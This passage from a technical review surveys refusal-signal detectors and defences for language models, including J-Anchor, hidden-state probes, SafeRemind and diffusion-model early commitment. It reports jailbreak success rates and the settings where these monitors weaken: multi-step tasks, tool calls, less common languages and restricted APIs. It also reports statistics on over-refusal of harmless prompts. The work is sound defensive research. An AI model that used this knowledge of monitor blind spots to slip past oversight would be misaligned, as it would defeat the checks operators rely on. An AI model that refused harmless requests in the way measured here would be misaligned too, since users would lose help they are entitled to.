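The token-probability classifier predicts what the model will do, so it repeats the model's mistakes, while a classifier trained to detect harm makes different ones. Howard and colleagues also tested Truncated Polynomial Classifiers, which use the model's hidden states to flag harmful prompts. On one model, this method selected up to 77 per cent of the JailbreakBench prompts that the model would have answered, though some of those were harmful.

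### Restoring a refusal signal that fades

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals through a supplied harmful opening, which often makes an aligned model comply. Both signals weakened as the opening grew longer, but refusal fell faster. By the end of the opening, the refusal signal had dropped to its level on harmless prompts, while the harmfulness signal was still detectable.

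They read these signals through the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state in an earlier layer into vocabulary probabilities:

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W \, \text{Norm}(J_{\ell} h^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $W$ contains the vectors of all vocabulary entries, Norm is the final rescaling step, and $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would affect the last layer. The older logit lens omits $J_\ell$ and treats an intermediate state as if it came from the last layer.

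J-Anchor uses the Jacobian lens to turn two word lists into directions in the hidden states. One contains refusal words such as "sorry" and "unable", and the other contains words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". It measures both signals just before the answer begins, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. If they are high enough, it sets a target for refusal:

$$z^* = \rho \, \max(z_{\text{refusal}},\, z_{\text{harm}})$$

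If the scores are 1.5 for refusal and 2.0 for harm, and the strength $\rho$ is 3, the target is 6.0. While the model processes the supplied opening, J-Anchor raises the refusal signal wherever it is below the target. During the rest of the answer, J-Anchor intervenes only if the signal drops below its original level.

Without J-Anchor, attack success rates for short openings ranged from 54.1 to 89.0 per cent across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. J-Anchor cut them to at most 3.8 per cent. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts stayed at 7.6 per cent on Llama, but rose from 6.0 to 6.4 per cent on Qwen and from 12.0 to 16.0 per cent on Gemma.

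### Logits and hidden states on the same data

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the Jacobian lens matters by replacing it with other ways of finding the refusal direction. The table shows attack success rates in per cent on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, after an opening of 500 tokens.

| Source of the directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
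| No defence | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| Random | 80.5 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Logit lens | 79.9 | 2.6 | 31.9 | 13.7 |
| Difference between hidden states | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 17.9 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

The logit lens worked little better than a random direction on Llama, although it used the same refusal words as the Jacobian lens. Output vectors therefore do not reliably show how some models represent refusal in earlier layers. The Gemma results provide little evidence about this, because random directions also stopped the attack on that model. The experiment compares ways to change hidden states, so it does not measure how well output probabilities detect harm.

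Park and colleagues compared their compliance-refusal margin with hidden states more directly. For each of their four models, they computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts at a layer about halfway through the network. The margin agreed with this direction in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. They link the disagreement to one model, for which their fixed word list was less suitable.

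This agreement suggests that a good word list can often capture the refusal signal without access to hidden states. It does not show that the list captures the model's recognition of harm, because both measurements tracked refusal. One could test that by comparing refusal mass with a harmfulness score, such as Latent Guard's, on the same successful jailbreaks and harmless requests.

### Access, training and use by developers

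Logits are easier to obtain than hidden states, and they let an operator see which words produced an alarm. Reading hidden states requires control of the model while it runs, which rules out most models that companies offer only through an online service. An operator also has to fit a hidden-state detector to each model. Latent Guard needs 200 examples for this. SingProbe needs a large training set, but the Sing Team has released versions for 29 open models.

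Detectors based on hidden states also need maintenance. *TrajGuard* says that specialised subjects such as medicine or law, and new kinds of attack, may require new reference data. It also acknowledges that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence could try to keep the hidden states away from the harmful region.

Some large developers nevertheless monitor answers through the model's internal representations. The Sing Team names Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Alibaba's Kelp as industrial examples, though this outside description does not establish how much of either company's traffic these systems screen. In the Sing Team's reproduction on Ling-3.0-flash, the Constitutional Classifiers++ training method located unsafe tokens almost exactly as well as SingProbe, with an AUC of 0.948 for both.

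Before building a full monitor, an operator running an open model can test whether hidden states help catch harmful requests that its logit detector missed. The operator can collect those requests, score them with Latent Guard, and set the threshold so that Latent Guard has the same false positive rate as the logit detector on the operator's own harmless traffic. If few of the missed requests score above that threshold, this kind of hidden-state detector is unlikely to be worth the extra work.

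## Models and settings in which the signal weakens

Most evidence for the refusal signal comes from models that answer a single English message immediately, writing from left to right. Many current models and services work differently. In some, the signal only moves to another position, but in others it may be missing.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through the request in a long trace, then writes an end marker and the answer. Its first token belongs to the trace and is usually a word such as "Okay", whether or not the model later refuses.

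In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that the first token of the thinking trace is a weak predictor of refusal. They ran thousands of harmful and harmless prompts through four open models and had four safety classifiers vote on whether each answer was a refusal. A predictor given only the first token had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on the model. A predictor given the last layer's hidden state at that token had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.97.

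The outcome is therefore largely predictable before the model visibly reasons. A list of refusal words would probably miss this signal, because neither "Sorry" nor "Sure" is likely to continue a trace. A detector that learns a weight for every token, as MULI does, might recover some of the signal, since the full set of logits preserves most of the last hidden state. Ri and colleagues tested the token that the model chose, not the probabilities of the other tokens.

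Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear classifier to estimate the probability of a refusal from a hidden state and applied it at every token of the trace. In models that often gave harmful answers, the score after a harmful prompt rose during the trace and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the trace. Models with better safety results showed little or no drop.

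The drop seems to affect the model's behaviour. Yin and colleagues looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that lowered the score most at this point. Switching off about 3 per cent of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10 per cent. Before that, the rate on JailbreakBench was 31.2 and 32.0 per cent for two of the weaker models.

It is less certain what the score measures before the drop. The classifier's examples of refusals came from harmful prompts and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it may detect harmful subjects as well as coming refusals. The high score during the trace could then partly reflect that the model has detected harm. This would match the earlier finding that hidden states at the end of a request reflect its harmfulness, while hidden states at the end of the fixed text that follows the request reflect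 the model's response.

The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. Ri and colleagues found that hidden states separated eventual refusals from eventual compliance well at the start of the trace, poorly in the middle and better again at the end. If harmful requests score high in the middle whether or not the model later complies, the two outcomes would be hard to distinguish there. They would become easier to distinguish again when the score drops for only some of the requests.

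### Where to take the reading

A reasoning model chooses the first word of its visible answer right after the marker that ends its reasoning. This position corresponds to the first token of other models' responses, and refusal and compliance words are likewise the competing candidates there. It is also the natural place to boost refusal, although neither study tested this.

The model reaches this position only after generating the whole trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. An operator could get an earlier reading by copying the unfinished trace, adding the end marker to the copy and computing the refusal mass of the next token. The original trace would continue unchanged, as the original answer does in SafeProbing.

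Results from Ri and colleagues suggest that such a reading could be informative quite early. They cut traces short at several points and had the model write eight answers from each. If $q$ is the share of the eight that were refusals, the disagreement between them is

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 0 when all eight have the same outcome and 1 when they split evenly. After a fifth of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model. A single dissenting answer already gives 0.44, so more than half of the shortened traces must have led to eight matching outcomes.

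An early reading could still overestimate how likely the model is to refuse. When Yin and colleagues ended the traces of their weaker models early, the models refused more often than after a full trace. Refusal mass from a shortened trace therefore needs its own threshold, and a second reading at the real start of the answer would catch cases where the tendency to refuse disappears late in the trace.

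Counting refusal words inside the trace is a poor substitute, because a model can write that a request is illegal and then fulfil it. Ri and colleagues had three large models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15 and 34 per cent of traces, depending on the model, changed direction at least once, and between 71 and 92 per cent of these changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

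### Adding safety reminders to the trace

Some defences try to make the model reconsider while it reasons. Ri and colleagues tested three of them:

- SafePath starts the trace with a short sentence about thinking of safety first.
- PSR pauses every 32 tokens to ask the model whether the text is harmful, and rewrites the last stretch if the model says yes.
- SafeRemind adds a reminder to consider possible harm when the entropy of the next-token probabilities falls well below its recent average.

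SafeRemind is the closest of these to a gate based on token probabilities, but it triggers on growing confidence rather than refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts answered, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused. Most of the harmful prompts were disguised, and the harmless ones came from collections designed to provoke over-refusal, so both rates are higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

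| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

No defence made any model both answer fewer harmful prompts and refuse fewer harmless ones. The worst result was for Phi-4-Reasoning with SafeRemind, which refused 66.7 per cent of the harmful prompts and 70.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Without SafeRemind, the model refused harmful prompts more often than harmless ones.

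On Olmo, all three defences increased refusals of harmful prompts more than refusals of harmless ones. A general shift towards refusal can have the same effect on a model that initially refuses few prompts of either kind, so this result does not prove that Olmo became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reminders mostly shift models towards refusal, and their data largely support this.

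### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with an answer in which every position is masked. At each step, it predicts a token for every masked position, and the sampling program makes some of these predictions final. The first word of the answer may be among the last to become final. Anyone building a detector therefore has to choose a step as well as a position at which to read the probabilities.

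Wang and colleagues derived refusal tokens with the method described earlier and tracked them in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, across the first 16 positions of answers to harmful prompts. They recorded a refusal signal if a refusal token was the most probable candidate for any of these positions at any step. They also measured persistence, the largest number of consecutive steps in which the refusal mass stayed above its threshold before the program committed a token.

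| | LLaDA, safe answers | LLaDA, unsafe answers | Dream, safe answers | Dream, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal at some point (%) | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| Refusal token committed (%) | 98 | 4.1 | 100 | 2 |
| Average persistence (steps) | 21.28 | 7.41 | 18.77 | 4.86 |

Whether a refusal token reaches the top rank barely predicts whether the answer will be safe. With 16 positions and many steps, this can easily happen by chance. Some of the listed tokens are also ordinary words, such as "really" and "information" on Dream's list. How long refusal tokens persist is much more informative. They persist about three times as long in LLaDA's safe answers as in its unsafe ones, and nearly four times as long in Dream's.

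The comparison covers only harmful prompts, and it shows that the signal's persistence can help predict whether a model will refuse one. An operator would also need to know how long the signal lasts after harmless requests, especially those on sensitive subjects.

Wang and colleagues turned persistence into a defence, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment. In the early steps, it examines masked positions near the start of the answer and compares the refusal mass $m_{\text{ref}}$ with the compliance mass $m_{\text{cmp}}$, the summed probability of a short list of compliance tokens:

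$$m_{\text{ref}} \geq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad m_{\text{ref}} \geq m_{\text{cmp}} + \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold for an active signal and $\delta$ is a required lead. A refusal token must also be among the top candidates. If all these conditions hold for three steps in a row, the program commits the most probable refusal token at that position.

Three steps is well below the average persistence, even in unsafe answers. The rule can therefore produce refusals where the model would otherwise have answered, but such a low threshold might also turn some harmless answers into refusals.

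On HarmBench, the defence lowered the attack success rate from 28.75 to 23.25 per cent for LLaDA and from 10.00 to 5.25 per cent for Dream. Under DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models, the rate fell from 40.50 to 34.00 per cent for LLaDA and from 26.50 to 12.75 per cent for Dream. LLaDA's rate on plain StrongREJECT prompts rose from 1.28 to 1.60 per cent, a difference of one prompt. Scores for school maths and news classification fell by at most half a percentage point. These tasks contain few requests that a model might mistake for harmful, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

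### Weak or altered safety training

A refusal signal should be weak in a model that never learned to refuse, and MULI generally worked better on models that resist jailbreaks. But a model without safety training can still have some tendency to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, which gave harmful answers to 86.26 and 66.45 per cent of StrongREJECT prompts respectively. On a mixed set of harmful prompts, they committed "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step whenever one of these was already the most probable token for some position. Doing this at the earliest steps lowered the attack success rate even in the base models, though most of the benefit was gone by the eighth step. Refusal words must therefore sometimes have been the most probable tokens, probably because the training text contains refusals.

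Further training can also change the signal in a model that already refuses well. Ri and colleagues fine-tuned their four models with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of careful reasoning about safety. The share of harmful prompts that GPT-OSS-20B answered then rose from 26.5 to 71.7 per cent, while the share of harmless prompts it refused fell from 44.9 to 14.8 per cent. Across the models trained with STAR-1 or SafeKey, a related method, the AUC for predicting the outcome from the first hidden state fell by 0.11 on average.

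An operator should therefore recalibrate after any fine-tuning, including safety fine-tuning. If someone has deliberately trained a model to stop refusing, a signal based on harmfulness is a better option because it can survive that training. A separate safety classifier avoids the problem because it does not depend on the main model's training.

### Other languages

Translating the word list into other languages helps when the model refuses in words that the English list lacks, but not when the model's tendency to refuse is weak. Oppong and colleagues found a weak tendency for most of their combinations of model and African language. The model may also refuse in a different language from the request, so the list should cover both languages.

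Asking the model to grade the request depends less on how the model words a refusal, but on Llama-3-8B even SelfGrader let through more Bengali prompts than it did other attacks. An operator therefore needs to set and test a threshold for each language the service supports. A single threshold based on mostly English traffic could perform well overall but miss nearly every harmful request in a less common language.

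### Refusals without refusal words

Some refusals contain no apology. A model may instead suggest a safer activity, give general advice or direct the user to a support service, and such an answer can begin like any helpful one. The phrase list in refusal-gated decoding missed some of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, mainly because they began with deflections like these or with other phrases not on the list.

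A detector that reads refusal mass may miss fewer harmful requests than one that checks for a list of refusal phrases. The phrase list works only if the model opens with a listed phrase, while refusal mass can be high even if "I'm sorry" is only the second most likely opening. This advantage would shrink in a model trained to redirect from the start, since training would raise the probability of other words. Such a model could have low refusal mass when it is handling a harmful request well.

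Models also differ in how well a fixed list describes their refusals. Park and colleagues expected their compliance-refusal margin to fall as the hidden state moved towards refusal. Both of the mismatches mentioned earlier occurred on Qwen2.5-7B, where the margin instead rose with movement towards refusal, though weakly, under two of the three attacks.

To find missed refusals, an operator can have a judge label a sample of answers to harmful requests, then check the openings of refusals that contain none of the listed words. The operator can add distinctive openings to the list but should leave off those that also begin many ordinary answers, because they would raise the false positive rate. If most redirections start with such common openings, the operator needs a detector that judges the request or the answer instead.

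### Harm spread over several steps

A user can spread a harmful task over several messages, or an agent (a model that acts by calling software tools) can carry it out through a series of actions. Each step may look harmless by itself.

The multi-turn attack in Park and colleagues' experiments only partially tests this, because its last message is openly harmful. Even so, the signal was unreliable. The margin before the first token separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.536 on Qwen, barely better than guessing, and 0.700 on Gemma. Only three attacks succeeded on Llama and three on Mistral, too few to say much about either model.

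The average margin during the answer also sometimes favoured refusal even though the judge labelled the answer harmful. This happened in half of the 24 successful attacks on Qwen, but in only 10 of the 261 successful attacks in the other eleven combinations.

Neither Park and colleagues nor the two studies of reasoning models tested tasks in which every step looks harmless, so how the signal would behave there is a matter of inference. Training raises refusal probabilities after text that resembles the harmful training examples. If no step resembles them, there is little reason to expect the refusal mass to rise at any point, and lowering the threshold would mainly flag harmless steps. Adding up the scores over a conversation would not solve this, because long harmless conversations would also reach high totals.

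The model has the earlier messages in its context, so it could in principle recognise where they are leading. Asking it directly would be a better way to find out than waiting for refusal words. For example, the service could show the model the whole series of requests or planned actions and have it grade their combined purpose, as SelfGrader does for a single request. This would still fail if the user split the task between separate conversations.

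The signal also weakens when a model calls tools. A call follows a strict format, so once the model has begun one, the next token may be a bracket or a field name, and refusal words are very unlikely whether or not the action is harmful. An operator would have to measure the probability of refusal words while the model can still choose between calling a tool and replying to the user. The operator would also need to calibrate the measurement on harmless tool calls, because thresholds from ordinary conversations would not apply.

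### What a provider's interface returns

An operator who runs an open model can read every logit, but a provider's API may return only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, or none at all.

When Park and colleagues simulated such a limit on Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured the correlation between the margin computed from the visible tokens and the full margin. A correlation of 1 would mean that no useful information was lost.

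| Attack | Correlation, top 20 | Correlation, top 200 | Refusal tokens visible in top 200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | −0.12 | 0.47 | 10.6 |
| GCG | −0.01 | 0.04 | 10.9 |
| DeepInception | −0.07 | 0.39 | 6.5 |

With 20 tokens, the recomputed margin was useless, and with 200 it was still unreliable. The margin is unusually sensitive to this limit because it averages the logits of many words that are unlikely at any given position.

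Refusal mass is easier to estimate because hidden tokens can't have a high probability. Let $M_{\text{visible}}$ be the summed probability of the refusal tokens that the interface shows, $h$ the number of listed refusal tokens that it hides, and $p_{20}$ the probability of the twentieth token. Then

$$M_{\text{visible}} \leq M \leq M_{\text{visible}} + h\,p_{20}$$

Suppose that two of eight refusal tokens are visible and have a total probability of 0.004, and that the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0005. The refusal mass is then between 0.004 and 0.007, so it is below a threshold of 0.01 but could be on either side of a threshold of 0.005.

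Some interfaces also let the operator add a constant to a chosen token's logit, which Park and colleagues mention as a possible way to read specific tokens. If the interface reports probabilities after the change, a large constant $d$ makes the token visible, and subtracting $d$ from its log-odds gives the original value. For example, a token with a probability of 0.002 has log-odds of −6.21. Adding 8 raises this to 1.79, so the interface reports a probability of 0.86. The operator can convert that to log-odds and subtract 8 to recover the original 0.002. Reading a whole list this way could take an extra request for each token, which adds cost and delay.

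Methods that use only the shape of the distribution need less access. Candogan and colleagues' detector worked on commercial models that returned only five tokens per position. SelfGrader could also work with a limited set of returned tokens if the set included the most likely grades.

Access to token probabilities can differ between models from the same provider and change over time. Before choosing a method, an operator should check the exact model's current documentation for how many tokens the interface returns probabilities for, whether those probabilities reflect the temperature and any added constants, and whether they cover the start of the visible answer when the model reasons first. Providers have a reason to restrict access because the same probabilities can also help people attack models.
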